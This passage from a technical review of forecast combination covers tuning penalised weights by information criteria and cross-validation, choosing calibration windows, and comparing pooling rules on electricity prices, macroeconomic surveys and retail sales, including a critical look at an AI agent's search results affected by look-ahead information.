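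Because ridge keeps every coefficient, its degrees of freedom are instead the sum of the factors S(k)/(S(k) + λ) over the components. The sum is 2.4 in the earlier example with four components and λ = 5.

### Cross-validation

Cross-validation needs no count of coefficients. For LASSO it works as follows:

1. Divide the past periods into V groups, called folds.
2. For each candidate λ, estimate the weights without the first fold and forecast the outcomes in it.
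3. Repeat this for every fold and add up the squared errors.
4. Choose the λ with the smallest total and re-estimate the weights on all the periods.

Leave-one-out cross-validation treats each period as its own fold. A cautious variant chooses the largest λ whose error is within one standard error of the minimum error.

Dependence over time makes cross-validation less reliable. The standard version assigns periods to folds at random, so the periods next to an omitted one usually stay in the data used to estimate the weights. If errors in neighbouring periods are similar, the weights can fit noise that those periods share with the omitted one. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022) warns that cross-validation then understates the true error. Cross-validation also tends to select too small a λ, because a more flexible fit scores better by fitting noise that will not recur in future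 periods.

When annual growth rates are forecast every quarter, consecutive outcomes share three of their four quarters. Cross-validation can allow for this overlap by also omitting the quarters around the held-out one, which *lassopack* (2019), a guide to penalised regression software, describes as h-block cross-validation. Omitting three quarters on each side leaves only 13 quarters of a 20-quarter window for estimating the weights.

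Another remedy is to validate only forwards in time. The user estimates the weights on the first stretch of data, forecasts the next period, moves one period on and repeats. The estimation window can grow or keep a fixed length. For forecasts h periods ahead, the window must end at least h periods before the one being scored, and earlier if outcomes are published late. This imitates real use, but *Forecasting* (2020), a broad review of the field, notes that such schemes do not use the data optimally and may not be feasible when data are scarce. *Evaluating time series forecasting models* (2019) says variants of ordinary cross-validation can be useful when series are short or stationary, meaning that their behaviour does not change over time. Random folds are also valid for models built only on a series' own past if their errors are uncorrelated.

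The forward method can be as simple as one held-out validation period. *No-Regret Forecasting with Egalitarian Committees* picks λ from a grid by accuracy over a fixed number of recent periods. Feng and colleagues estimate optimal weights on one period and use the next to decide how far to move toward equal weights. Let e(t) be the error of the optimally weighted forecast in the second period, measured as forecast minus outcome, and d(t) its difference from the simple average. Their formula for the share of equal weights then reduces to

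s = (sum over t of d(t)e(t)) / (sum over t of d(t)²),

with values below 0 set to 0 and values above 1 set to 1. The share is large when the optimally weighted forecast is too high whenever it is above the simple average. For the equity premium it was close to 1 one month ahead and fell at longer horizons.

### Criteria against cross-validation

Uniejewski compared BIC with seven-fold cross-validation in LASSO models of German and Spanish electricity prices, with a separate regression for each hour, fitted to 728 days of data. The table gives the RMSE for 2017 to 2021. The least-squares figures follow from the percentage differences Uniejewski reports.

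| Market and number of inputs | Least squares | LASSO, λ from BIC | LASSO, λ from cross-validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 17 | 13.55 | 15.23 | 13.91 |
| Germany, 277 | 12.65 | 17.74 | 11.94 |
| Spain, 16 | 9.78 | 10.57 | 9.81 |
| Spain, 229 | 10.35 | 12.63 | 9.39 |

Cross-validation beat BIC in all four comparisons, by far the most when there were many inputs. Least squares, which has no penalty, also beat BIC every time, so BIC almost certainly chose too large a λ. With 728 observations, BIC adds 6.6 to its criterion for each coefficient, which can exclude many inputs that each help a little.

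The pool of 673 forecasts has the opposite problem. Hundreds of its inputs add almost nothing, so a high penalty for each extra input is useful. No criterion is therefore best everywhere. In *Day-ahead electricity price forecasting with high-dimensional structures* (2018), the source of Uniejewski and Maciejowska's procedure for selecting λ, HQC gave the best LASSO price models on average.

Uniejewski also concludes that cross-validation does about as well as choosing settings with knowledge of the test results. That comparison covers only the second parameter of penalties such as the elastic net and the choice between BIC and cross-validation. Even the "best" models used a λ chosen by BIC or cross-validation, so the comparison does not measure the loss from not knowing the best λ.

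*Flexible global forecast combinations* measures the loss from choosing a parameter by cross-validation rather than in hindsight. The parameter controls how far different forecasting tasks share the same weights. On the United States Survey of Professional Forecasters for 2017 to 2019, the MSFE was on average 6% higher with cross-validation than with the best value in hindsight. A loss of that size would cancel many of the gains over the simple average in earlier sections. The best value in hindsight ranged across the whole grid, from 0.001 to 1,000.

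### Which values of λ to try

The candidate values of λ form a grid, usually with equal ratios between neighbouring values because the useful range covers several orders of magnitude. In Diebold and Shin's grid, each value is about 16% larger than the previous one.

As the LASSO section showed, a good value of λ depends on the units of the data. Moving from euros to cents makes every squared error 10,000 times as large, so λ has to grow by the same factor to leave the weights unchanged.

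The value of λ also depends on how the software writes the loss. The formulas here add up the squared errors, but the widely used R package glmnet divides that sum by 2n before adding the penalty, so its λ is smaller by a factor of 2n. That factor is 40 for 20 quarters and 8,736 for 4,368 hours. Diebold and Shin report a best λ of 0.38 for LASSO, and a reader who uses it on the wrong scale will apply a penalty 40 times too heavy or too light.

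The right grid of λ values depends on the loss function. Lipiecki and Uniejewski (2025), in *Isotonic Quantile Regression Averaging for uncertainty quantification of electricity price forecasts*, combine 25 forecasts by quantile regression and use BIC to choose λ from 20 values between 0.01 and 10. That range cannot be copied into a least-squares combination, even for the same market, because their loss grows in proportion to the error instead of its square. Moving from euros to cents would multiply the right λ by 100 in their method, but by 10,000 in least squares.

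A grid that adapts to the data avoids these problems. As the LASSO section showed, every weight is zero once λ reaches twice the largest absolute value, across forecasts i, of the sum over t of f(i,t)y(t). If the regression has an unpenalised constant, the series should be centred first. The grid can start at that value of λ and fall in equal ratios to, say, a ten-thousandth of it. For egalitarian LASSO, the formula uses y(t) minus the simple average forecast in place of y(t). If the chosen λ is at either end of the grid, the grid may be too short.

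Several values of λ near the best one often have almost the same estimated error, so small chance differences determine which is chosen. *Lasso-based forecast combinations for forecasting realized variances* (2016) avoids the choice by averaging the forecasts from all the values of λ. Its LASSO models predict the volatility of financial returns from past volatility, but the same averaging can be applied directly to pooling forecasts.

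### The length of the averaging window

The averaging window involves the same trade-off as a calibration window. A long one gives steadier weights, and a short one adapts faster when the forecasters' relative accuracy changes. For the two forecasts with uncorrelated errors and variances of 1 and 1.5, the best weights are 0.6 and 0.4, and estimating the first weight from T quarters gives it a variance of about 0.24/T. If the best weight also drifts, moving each quarter by a random step with a standard deviation of 0.02, the window averages over outdated values, which adds about 0.0004T/3 to the weight's expected squared error. The total is smallest at T = 42 quarters, more than ten years. If the steps are half as large, the best window is twice as long.

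Even the best window may give less accurate forecasts than the simple average. At T = 42, the two sources of error together raise the error variance by 0.028 above its minimum, while the simple average raises it by 0.025 when the best weight is near 0.6.

Nobody knows how fast the weights drift, and researchers mostly pick a round number for the window. Uniejewski and Maciejowska use 182 days, and Lipiecki and Uniejewski use 364. Diebold and Shin use 20 quarters, although much shorter windows did best in their European Central Bank survey test. *No-Regret Forecasting with Egalitarian Committees* notes that cross-validation could select the window length but rarely does. The user can compare a few lengths in the same validation exercise used for λ.

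Most of these studies re-estimate the weights on a rolling window, and Uniejewski and Maciejowska also choose λ again each day. Each layer of estimation needs past data, and their method needs 910 days of prices before the first combined forecast. Choosing λ with an information criterion requires no extra days, because it reuses the 182 days on which the weights are estimated, whereas a separate validation period would require more.

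### Forecasters who enter and leave

A combination regression needs a complete table of forecasts. Pools of models rarely have gaps, but survey participants join, leave and skip rounds. *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (Shin, 2026) extends Diebold and Shin's panel of 23 forecasters to 2025. It fills gaps within a forecaster's record by linear interpolation, and replaces missing forecasts from those who have stopped answering with the average of the others. Interpolation uses the forecaster's next answer, which was not available at the time. Filling the gap with the forecaster's last answer, adjusted for how the average has moved since, would avoid this.

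When a forecaster with a nonzero weight doesn't respond, the user can rescale the remaining weights. Suppose the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the second forecaster is missing, and the others predict 2.0% and 1.5%. Rescaling gives a combined forecast of (0.5 × 2.0 + 0.2 × 1.5)/0.7 = 1.86%. Replacing the missing forecast with the simple average of the other two, 1.75%, gives 1.83%.

When forecasters' records differ in length, one who skipped 2009 will look better than one who answered. Measuring each error relative to the error of that quarter's simple average forecast reduces this problem. Newcomers have no record, but a rule that shrinks weights toward 1/N can start them at 1/N.

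### Hindsight in published results

Ex post tuning means choosing a setting after seeing the test results, while ex ante tuning uses only what was known when the forecast was made. Ex post results show how well a method could have done with the best setting, rather than what a user would have achieved, and they favour methods with many settings to try.

Chance alone can produce large gains. In Diebold and Shin's test, peLASSO's MSFE was 13% below the simple average's, with a Diebold-Mariano statistic of 1.06, so the standard error of the difference was about 12% of the simple average's MSFE. Among five unrelated rules that were all exactly as accurate as the simple average, the best would look about 14% better on average. Neighbouring values of λ give similar forecasts, so 200 of them amount to far fewer than 200 independent tries, but a handful of independent tries is enough to produce a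 gain this large by chance.

Shin's extension adds results for 2017 to 2025. It also includes three searches in which an AI coding agent wrote and tested 661 programs in total to find a better way of tuning peLASSO on the original sample. Shin assembled the data for 2017 to 2025 only after the searches had ended. The table gives RMSE divided by the simple average's RMSE.

| Rule | 2000–2016 | 2017–2025 | 2017–2025 without 2020 |
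|---|---|---|---|
| peLASSO, λ best for 2000–2016 | 0.930 | 1.065 | 1.214 |
| peLASSO, λ best for each period | 0.930 | 0.995 | 0.960 |
| peLASSO, λ from cross-validation | 0.964 | 1.027 | 1.134 |
| Best average of up to 6, 20-quarter window | 0.954 | 0.974 | 0.932 |
| Agent search 1 | 0.858 | 0.945 | 0.861 |
| Agent search 2 | 0.510 | 0.811 | 0.739 |
| Agent search 3 | 0.808 | 1.089 | 1.165 |

The λ that gave a 7% gain in the original period gave a 6.5% loss in the later one. Choosing λ by cross-validation halved the original gain and also led to a loss in the later period. Even a λ chosen in hindsight for 2017–2025 gained only 0.5%, so the poor results in those years come mostly from the method, not the tuning. None of the later gains in the table is significant at the 10% level. The four quarters of 2020 account for about 87% of the simple average's squared error, so the last column is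 more informative.

Much of the second search's gain probably comes from information that a forecaster would not have had. The winning program subtracts 80% of the latest error from the combined forecast, and without that step its ratio for 2017–2025 is 0.990. Shin's test, like Diebold and Shin's, gives the program outcomes up to the quarter before the target quarter, including some that had not been published at the time of the survey. Consecutive errors share most of their quarters, so the latest error, which a forecaster could not yet have calculated, is a strong predictor of the next.

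Shin scores the later period only once because a holdout that researchers consult repeatedly becomes part of the search. Shin also cautions that a language model's training data may already contain information about those years.

Hindsight can affect results in less obvious ways. Uniejewski and Maciejowska clearly label the settings they chose ex post and select λ automatically in the others, but they recommend BIC over AIC and HQC based on results from the same test period. The choice of pool, the upper limit on K and the use of revised data can also introduce hindsight.

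### A procedure

1. For each past forecast date, list the outcomes that had been published by then, and use no others for that date.
2. Set aside the most recent stretch of data for one final test.
3. Pick two or three window lengths and build a λ grid from the data, as described above. Include the simple average among the candidates.
4. Move through the remaining dates in order. At each one, estimate the weights for every combination of window and λ, forecast the next outcome and store the error.
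5. At each date, use the setting with the lowest average error so far. If several are nearly tied, average their forecasts or take the heaviest penalty. With thousands of observations and too little history for validation, choose λ by BIC instead.
6. Compare the resulting sequence of forecasts with the simple average. Do not use the best single setting found at the end, because nobody could have known it.
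7. Run the chosen procedure once on the data set aside in step 2. If it does not beat the simple average there, use the simple average.

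## Which rule won on 673 electricity price forecasts?

Uniejewski and Maciejowska compared LASSO, principal components, LPCA and several simple averages in four electricity markets. Of the rules a forecaster could have used at the time, LPCA had the lowest average error, 10.3% below that of a single model estimated on two years of data. Its lead over the other pooling rules was much smaller, at about 4% over the simple average of the whole pool and less than a tenth of a percentage point over a weighted average of six hand-picked forecasts.

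### One regression, 673 windows

The prices come from day-ahead markets, where an auction around noon sets the prices for all 24 hours of the next day. The four markets are Germany, the Nordic exchange Nord Pool, Spain, and the ComEd zone of PJM in the United States. The data run from January 2015 to December 2019. Uniejewski and Maciejowska left out 2020 because the pandemic changed how the markets behaved.

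Every forecast in the pool comes from the same regression, with separate coefficients for each hour of the day. Its inputs are the prices at the same hour one, two and seven days earlier, the previous day's lowest, highest and last prices, and an indicator for each weekday. It also uses grid operators' forecasts, published before the auction, of demand in every market, wind power in the three European ones, and solar power in Germany and Spain. To limit the influence of price spikes, Uniejewski and Maciejowska first replace each value with the value of the same rank in a normal distribution, and convert the forecasts back at the end.

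Forecasting one day with all 673 windows takes 673 × 24 = 16,152 regressions. The weights again come from the latest 182 days. The test period is the 916 days from 29 June 2017 to 31 December 2019. Uniejewski and Maciejowska calculate the percentage change in each rule's MAE relative to the 728-day model, then average the four percentages. They compare against that model because forecasters usually use the longest available window.

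### Nobody can know the best window in advance

The table gives the MAE of single windows, in each market's currency per megawatt-hour. The last row uses the window that turned out best over the test period.

| Calibration window | Germany | Nord Pool | Spain | PJM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56 days | 5.339 | 2.210 | 3.181 | 3.674 |
| 364 days | 5.599 | 2.163 | 3.141 | 3.352 |
| 728 days | 5.875 | 2.241 | 3.264 | 3.308 |
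| Best in hindsight | 5.139 | 2.159 | 3.100 | 3.299 |

The error tends to rise with window length in Germany and fall in PJM, with no consistent trend in the other two markets. In PJM, the 56-day window that had worked well in Germany did 11% worse than the 728-day window.

The German daytime regression has 16 coefficients. Under the ideal conditions described earlier, estimating them from 56 days raises the expected squared error by about 41%, compared with 2% for 728 days. The 56-day window still beat the 728-day window in three of the four markets, so the relationship between prices and their drivers must have changed a good deal within two years. To pick a window, a forecaster would need to know how fast that relationship will change next.

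Fezzi and Mosetti (2020) point out in *Size Matters* that the literature offers no guidelines on how long the estimation window should be. The earlier studies they list simply used nine months, ten months or a year. Uniejewski chose 728 days for his comparison of penalties after limited tests against three shorter windows.

### From one window to many

Hubicka, Marcjasz and Weron (2018), in *A note on averaging day-ahead electricity price forecasts across calibration windows*, proposed averaging one model's forecasts across windows of 28 to 728 days. They found that this gave better results than selecting a single "optimal" length, and that averaging over a few carefully selected windows did better still. Marcjasz, Serafin and Weron (2018), in *Selection of Calibration Windows for Day-Ahead Electricity Price Forecasting*, repeated the exercise on six year-long datasets and concluded that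 picking one window in advance is risky. They also introduced a weighted average that favours windows with smaller recent errors, and reported that it almost always beat equal weights.

Separately, Maciejowska and Nowotarski (2015), in *Principle component forecast averaging*, had used principal components to pool forecasts of British electricity prices and deal with their collinearity and common bias. Maciejowska, Uniejewski and Serafin (2020), in *PCA Forecast Averaging*, then applied the method to the 673-window pool. They wanted to avoid hand-picking windows, which relies on expert knowledge that they warn may not carry over from one model or market to another.

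Their German results support the warning. The study covers the day-ahead price and two models of intraday prices, which traders agree on after the auction. The table shows the MAE, with the best window length in brackets.

| Method | Day-ahead price | Intraday, first model | Intraday, second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single window in hindsight | 5.041 (95 days) | 7.584 (438 days) | 4.974 (728 days) |
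| Simple average of all 673 | 5.062 | 7.437 | 5.011 |
| Average of six hand-picked windows | 4.875 | 7.464 | 5.135 |
| One principal component | 4.888 | 7.425 | 5.004 |
| Four principal components | 4.847 | 7.487 | 5.000 |

For the day-ahead price, four principal components beat the simple average by 4.2%. For the two intraday models, using one to four components never improved on the simple average by more than 0.3%. The six hand-picked windows did well for the day-ahead price but were the worst of these methods for the second intraday model.

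No average in the study beat the 728-day window for that second model. Maciejowska and colleagues had expected this because they consider the model well specified. If the coefficients are stable, the longest window estimates them best, and forecasts from shorter windows mostly add noise. So averaging over windows helps mainly when a model fits poorly or its coefficients drift.

### The results in four markets

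The LPCA experiment added LASSO to the comparison and extended it to three more markets. The six hand-picked windows are again 56, 84, 112, 714, 721 and 728 days. In the weighted version, each window's weight depends on its MAE over the latest 182 days.

| Rule | Germany | Nord Pool | Spain | PJM | Average change from 728-day model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 728-day model | 5.875 | 2.241 | 3.264 | 3.308 | – |
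| Best window in hindsight | 5.139 | 2.159 | 3.100 | 3.299 | −5.4% |
| Simple average of all 673 | 5.275 | 2.068 | 3.021 | 3.270 | −6.6% |
| Six windows, equal weights | 5.059 | 1.970 | 2.917 | 3.206 | −9.9% |
| Six windows, weighted | 5.014 | 1.966 | 2.913 | 3.204 | −10.2% |
| LASSO, λ from AIC | 5.853 | 2.304 | 3.285 | 3.998 | +6.0% |
| LASSO, λ from HQC | 5.221 | 2.084 | 2.968 | 3.542 | −5.0% |
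| LASSO, λ from BIC | 5.005 | 1.989 | 2.898 | 3.259 | −9.7% |
| Components, K from BIC | 5.018 | 1.987 | 2.953 | 3.252 | −9.3% |
| LPCA, λ from BIC | 4.923 | 1.979 | 2.924 | 3.217 | −10.3% |

The simple average beat the best single window in three of the four markets, even though that window could only be identified in hindsight. LPCA beat that window in all four, by between 2.5% and 8.3%.

Germany is the exception for the simple average because short windows are more accurate there, but the pool contains mostly longer ones. Of the 673 windows, 365 are a year or longer and only 57 are 112 days or shorter, so long windows get most of the weight in the simple average. Averaging just six windows, three short and three long, gives each kind half the weight.

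LASSO's results depend heavily on the criterion that chooses λ. AIC penalizes each coefficient only lightly, so LASSO keeps too many near-identical forecasts. With AIC, it did worse than the simple average in every market, and 21% worse than the 728-day model in PJM. With BIC, it was among the better rules. The criterion hardly matters for principal components, where the average changes were −9.1% with AIC, −9.3% with BIC and −9.2% with HQC, or for LPCA, where they were −10.0%, −10.3% and −10.1%.

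Uniejewski and Maciejowska applied the Giacomini-White test to the daily MAEs. LPCA was significantly more accurate than the simple average and the component rules in every market. It was significantly more accurate than LASSO in two markets, and the difference was not significant in the other two.

### Measured against the simple average

The captions of the results tables wrongly name the simple average as the benchmark. The formula for the percentage change uses the 728-day model, and the simple average has an entry of −6.6%, which would be zero if it were the benchmark. The slides for Uniejewski's thesis defence, *Forecasting wholesale electricity prices to support decision-making in power companies* (2023), show the same results with the 728-day model as the baseline row. A reader who trusts the captions would think LPCA improved on the simple average by 10.3%, about two and a half times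 the true figure.

The next table recalculates the reductions in MAE relative to the simple average of all 673 forecasts.

| Rule | Germany | Nord Pool | Spain | PJM | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LPCA, BIC | 6.7% | 4.3% | 3.2% | 1.6% | 4.0% |
| Six windows, weighted | 4.9% | 4.9% | 3.6% | 2.0% | 3.9% |
| Six windows, equal weights | 4.1% | 4.8% | 3.4% | 2.0% | 3.6% |
| LASSO, BIC | 5.1% | 3.8% | 4.1% | 0.3% | 3.3% |
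| Components, BIC | 4.9% | 3.9% | 2.3% | 0.5% | 2.9% |

LPCA ranks first only because of its results in Germany. In the other three markets, the plain average of six forecasts was 0.2% to 0.5% more accurate than LPCA, and the weighted average was 0.4% to 0.7% more accurate. These differences are tiny, but the plain average is also simpler than LPCA, since it needs only 144 regressions a day and no history of past forecasts.

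The comparison is somewhat unfair to LPCA, because the six window lengths were informed by earlier work. Marcjasz and colleagues had already tested averages over windows on German, Nord Pool and PJM prices. They had not used Spanish prices, though, and the six windows beat LPCA there too. A stronger argument for LPCA is the second intraday model of 2020, for which the six windows did 2.5% worse than the simple average. A forecaster can't tell beforehand whether hand-picked windows will suit a new market or model. LPCA doesn't require that judgement, although it has a few settings of its own.

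The study reports only the MAE, although LASSO, the component regressions and LPCA all minimise squared errors. The ranking by RMSE could differ in markets with price spikes.

### How much the settings matter

Uniejewski and Maciejowska also ran each method with fixed settings for the whole test period. The table gives the average change from the 728-day model for three preset values and for the value that turned out best.

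| Method | Low setting | Middle setting | High setting | Best in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LASSO | +0.7% (λ = 0.01) | −9.7% (λ = 0.1) | −10.2% (λ = 1) | −11.0% |
| Components | −8.6% (K = 1) | −10.0% (K = 5) | −8.0% (K = 20) | −10.3% |
| LPCA | −9.3% (λ = 0.001) | −10.4% (λ = 0.01) | −7.5% (λ = 0.1) | −10.7% |

With λ chosen in hindsight, LASSO was more accurate than LPCA on average. Uniejewski and Maciejowska write that the aggregate results confirm LPCA as the most accurate method in this comparison, but their averages are −10.96% for LASSO and −10.65% for LPCA. LASSO was ahead by 0.9% in Germany and 0.7% in Spain, and LPCA by 0.1% in each of the other two markets.

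LPCA's advantage is that it loses little accuracy when a criterion has to choose λ. Switching from the best fixed λ to BIC worsens LASSO's result by 1.3 percentage points and LPCA's by 0.4. In Germany, BIC improved on LPCA's best fixed λ, with an MAE of 4.923 against 4.970. This is possible because BIC chooses a new λ every day, so λ can change with the market.

LPCA is stable because both ends of its penalty range give reasonable forecasts. With λ near zero it becomes a least-squares regression on 20 components, which scored −8.0%, and with a very heavy penalty it moves close to the simple average, which scored −6.6%. With the heaviest preset penalty, its MAE equalled the simple average's in PJM and was within 0.5% of it in Nord Pool and Spain. In Germany it was still 3.2% lower, so either the penalty was not heavy enough to reach the limit there or the constant in the regression was improving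 the forecast. LASSO on the raw forecasts does not approach a reasonable forecast when the penalty is light.

Uniejewski and Maciejowska describe LPCA in their abstract as insensitive to the choice of tuning parameter, which is fair in comparison with LASSO. Across the fixed settings, the typical deviation from a method's own average result was 5.2 percentage points for LASSO, 0.8 for LPCA and 0.6 for principal components. A bad λ can still reduce LPCA's gain over the simple average by about three points, which is most of that gain.

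### Shrinkage, selection and computing time

The two-step method from the LPCA section uses LASSO only to select the components, then re-estimates their coefficients by least squares. With BIC, it scored −8.8%, compared with −9.3% for the first K components and −10.3% for LPCA. Selection without shrinkage thus gave no gain on average, although it slightly beat the first K components in PJM (3.238 against 3.252).

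Uniejewski and Maciejowska conclude that shrinkage matters more than selection in this task, and they cite a 2018 study by Uniejewski and Rafał Weron that found the same for the inputs of price models. The conclusion is plausible, but the test covers only one criterion, and a λ that suits LASSO may not suit the two-step method. LASSO can keep a doubtful component at a small coefficient, but the two-step method then uses least squares, which restores that coefficient to full size. A heavier penalty in its first step might have helped.

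The 900-fold difference in computing time between LASSO and LPCA matters most to anyone who tunes λ daily, because they must fit all 20 candidate values each day. The difference applies only to the pooling step, since both methods first need the 16,152 regressions that produce the pool.

### Prices since 2021

The experiment ended just before electricity prices became far more volatile. *Data-driven Calibration Sample Selection and Forecast Combination in Electricity Price Forecasting*, by Tomasz Serafin and Weronika Nitka, covers prices in Germany, Spain and New England from 2021 to 2024. They use a regression similar to the earlier one, with fuel prices among the inputs. They describe the range of prices in Germany and Spain in 2022 to 2024 as roughly ten times as wide as before.

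Their own method estimates the regression on the past days that most resemble the day to be forecast, instead of on the most recent ones. It works as follows:

1. Measure how far each of the past 728 days is from the target day in recent prices, fuel costs and expected demand net of wind and solar power.
2. Estimate the regression on the k closest days.
3. To choose k, go through a validation period and record, for each day in it, the k that would have given the smallest error.
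4. Forecast the target day with every recorded k, and average the results.

The method is therefore also a forecast combination, over samples of similar days. The table gives the RMSE for Germany.

| Method | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 728-day window | 28.4 | 50.5 | 29.3 | 36.8 |
| Simple average of all 673 windows | 25.3 | 45.1 | 27.2 | 34.5 |
| Average of six hand-picked windows | 23.8 | 43.8 | 23.9 | 34.8 |
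| Average over samples of similar days | 23.3 | 41.9 | 22.6 | 34.0 |

Three markets over four years give 12 comparisons. The simple average of all 673 windows beat the single 728-day window in all 12, so pooling still helped during the energy crisis. The six hand-picked windows beat the simple average in nine, but in New England in 2024 they did 3% worse than the 728-day window. Averaging over samples of similar days beat all three alternatives in 11.

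Serafin and Nitka also tried fixing k at 182 or 364 days, which removes the averaging and cuts the computing time for four years of New England forecasts from about 15 minutes to just over a second. Those versions lost to the six-window average much more often, and they infer that the averaging contributes most to the accuracy. They tested neither LPCA nor LASSO weights, so how those methods rank after 2019 is unknown.

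Lipiecki and Uniejewski tested LASSO pooling more directly, for probabilistic forecasts. They combined 25 forecasts of German prices from 2020 to 2024, all from one small neural network trained 25 times from different random starts. Such forecasts are as close to duplicates as those from neighbouring windows. Quantile regression with a LASSO penalty was less accurate than a version with no tuning parameter, which only requires that higher point forecasts never lead to a lower predicted price range. A sensible constraint on the weights can evidently replace a tuned penalty, at least when the forecasts all come from the same model.

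### Pretrained models

Pooling improves on the individual models, which have themselves improved. *Foundation models for electricity price forecasting and battery arbitrage* (Lipiecki and Weron, 2026) compares nine pretrained models with two established methods on prices from Germany, Poland and Spain for 2021 to 2025. A pretrained model has learned from a large collection of other datasets and forecasts from the past data it is given, without training on the market in question.

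One of the established methods comes directly from the work on calibration windows. It is a regression with about 250 inputs, estimated on windows of 56, 84, 728 and 1,092 days. LASSO shrinks the coefficients and so chooses among the inputs of each model, and a simple average then combines the four forecasts. The other established method is a neural network designed for electricity prices. The table gives the MAE.

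| Model | Germany | Poland | Spain |
|---|---|---|---|
| LASSO regression, average of four windows | 15.93 | 14.86 | 13.33 |
| Neural network for electricity prices | 14.58 | 14.97 | 12.66 |
| TabPFN-3 (pretrained) | 12.59 | 13.25 | 11.18 |
| Chronos-2 (pretrained) | 16.13 | 14.76 | 12.94 |
| Moirai-2 (pretrained) | 21.84 | 18.21 | 15.33 |

Only Prior Labs' TabPFN models were significantly more accurate than both established methods in every market. TabPFN-3's MAE was 11% to 21% lower than that of the four-window average. Lipiecki and Weron note that Prior Labs trained these models only on artificial data, so the test prices cannot have been in the training data. Moirai-2 cannot use forecasts of demand or renewable generation, which probably explains much of its poor result.

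The gap between TabPFN-3 and the four-window average is several times LPCA's 4% gain over the simple average. The comparison is rough because the markets and years differ, but it suggests that someone with a pool of regressions would now gain more from a better model than from a better pooling rule. Averaging TabPFN-3's forecasts over several lengths of past data might lower the error further, but Lipiecki and Weron did not test this and used only a single stretch of 1,449 days.

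### From accuracy to profit

Uniejewski's defence slides cite a 2015 industry estimate that a 1% reduction in load and price forecasting errors saves about $600,000 a year for a company with a peak load of one gigawatt. In trading simulations, profits follow forecast accuracy less regularly. Serafin and Nitka simulated a battery owner who buys electricity in one hour of the day and sells it in another if the forecast price difference is large enough. The table shows the total simulated profits for 2021 to 2024.

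| Method | Germany (€) | Spain (€) | New England ($) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 728-day window | 55,331 | 9,573 | 2,424 |
| Simple average of all 673 windows | 57,284 | 11,707 | 2,636 |
| Average of six hand-picked windows | 58,058 | 11,165 | 2,724 |
| Average over samples of similar days | 57,918 | 11,250 | 2,938 |
| Perfect foresight | 74,106 | 20,500 | 6,852 |

All three ways of averaging earned more than the single window, but the most accurate one was also the most profitable only in New England. In Spain, the simple average of all 673 windows was the most profitable. Profit depends on picking the cheapest and most expensive hours and on the price difference between them. A forecast that is 10 euros too high in every hour has a poor RMSE but still identifies the right hours.

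Lipiecki and Weron found the same with their battery. In Germany, the most profitable TabPFN model had a 20% lower MAE than the four-window LASSO average and earned 3% more when the owner bid without price limits. When the owner set cautious limits on the bids, the neural network built for electricity prices earned more than any TabPFN model in all three markets.

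## When do pooling rules win in economics, finance and retail?

Economists and investors have far less data for estimating weights than electricity traders do. They usually combine ten to a hundred forecasts, with a few dozen quarters or about a hundred months of history. In these conditions, a simple average usually beats a single model chosen in advance. Estimated weights beat the simple average much less often, mainly when the forecasts differ a lot in accuracy or the history is long relative to the number of forecasts.

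### Pools against single models

Stock and Watson's 2004 study, *Combination Forecasts of Output Growth in a Seven-Country Data Set*, used quarterly data from 1959 to 1999 with up to 73 predictors per country. Each individual forecast came from one predictor. These forecasts were unstable over time and across countries, and on average they were less accurate than an autoregression, which forecasts growth from its own past. Combinations of them still often beat the autoregression.

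The same thing happened with share returns. Feng and colleagues made 13 forecasts of the equity premium, each from one predictor such as the dividend-price ratio or inflation, and scored them from January 2007 to August 2019. Twelve months ahead, 12 of the 13 had a larger MSFE than a forecast equal to the past average premium, and two had an MSFE more than twice as large. But the simple average of all 13 had an MSFE 17% below that benchmark, so the individual errors must have largely cancelled. The simple average also beat every single predictor at three, six and 24 months. One month ahead, it was 0.3% worse than the benchmark, and only the dividend-price ratio beat the benchmark, by just under 1%.

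Su, Guo and Zhang (2026), in *Regularized Ensemble Forecasting for Learning Weights from Historical and Current Forecasts*, used 50 teams' forecasts of Walmart's daily sales from the 2020 M5 competition. The researchers treated the first 21 days of each team's 28-day forecast as history and scored the last seven on 154 series, such as the sales of one store or one product category. Picking the team with the best record for each series gave errors 5% to 13% larger than those of the simple average.

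A pool of poor models can forecast worse than one decent model. *From Many Models, One* combines 1,000 forecasts of quarterly United States GDP growth from neural networks whose internal connections are random and fixed. Only the last step of each network, a ridge regression, is fitted to data. The researchers built 16 such pools from different network designs and tested their one-quarter-ahead forecasts over 48 quarters. The simple average was less accurate than an autoregression in 12 of the 16 pools.

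### Large pools and short histories

Stock and Watson compared simple averages with weights based on past errors, weights that drift over time, shrinkage toward equal weights and regressions on principal components of the forecasts. The most accurate rules, such as the simple average, reacted least to recent performance. Rules that let a regression set the weights, including principal components and light shrinkage, were less accurate. They found this hard to explain with a theory that assumes a stable economy.

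Part of the explanation is the size of the pools. Their shrinkage rule gives the least-squares weights a share of

δ = max(0, 1 − κN/(T − 1 − N))

and equal weights the rest, with κ set to 1/4, 1/2 or 1. With 20 forecasts and 40 quarters, κ = 1 gives δ = 0, which is the simple average. The lightest setting gives δ = 0.74. Under the ideal conditions described earlier, and if the simple average is 5% worse than the optimal weights, that blend would have an expected squared error about 52% above the optimum. So in a pool of this size the rule either becomes the simple average or keeps far too much of the estimated weights.

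The same problem is clearer in the Walmart pools, because Su and colleagues varied the number of teams while keeping the history at 21 days. The table gives the RMSE divided by the RMSE of a forecast that repeats the previous day's sales, averaged over the nine levels of aggregation in the Walmart sales series.

| Teams in the pool | Simple average | Team with the best record | Ridge regression | Weights from past errors | Su and colleagues' rule |
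|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.348 | 0.381 | 0.430 | 0.351 | 0.340 |
| 10 | 0.353 | 0.396 | 0.560 | 0.353 | 0.337 |
| 15 | 0.351 | 0.397 | 0.935 | 0.343 | 0.335 |
| 20 | 0.354 | 0.390 | 2.314 | 0.345 | 0.339 |
| 50 | 0.368 | 0.387 | 0.788 | 0.352 | 0.345 |

Ridge regression did worst with 20 teams, when there were almost as many weights as days. It could reproduce the past nearly perfectly, but only with large weights of opposite sign. With 50 teams, many sets of weights fit the past exactly, and ridge regression uses the smallest of them, so the error fell again. A heavier penalty would probably have helped. The software's default penalties are only 0.1, 1 and 10, which have almost no effect when sales are in the hundreds or thousands of units a day.

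The weights based on past errors assume that every pair of teams has the same error correlation, so a pool of 50 teams requires estimating 51 numbers instead of 1,275. These weights matched or beat the simple average in every pool with at least ten teams.

### A penalty that pulls toward past performance

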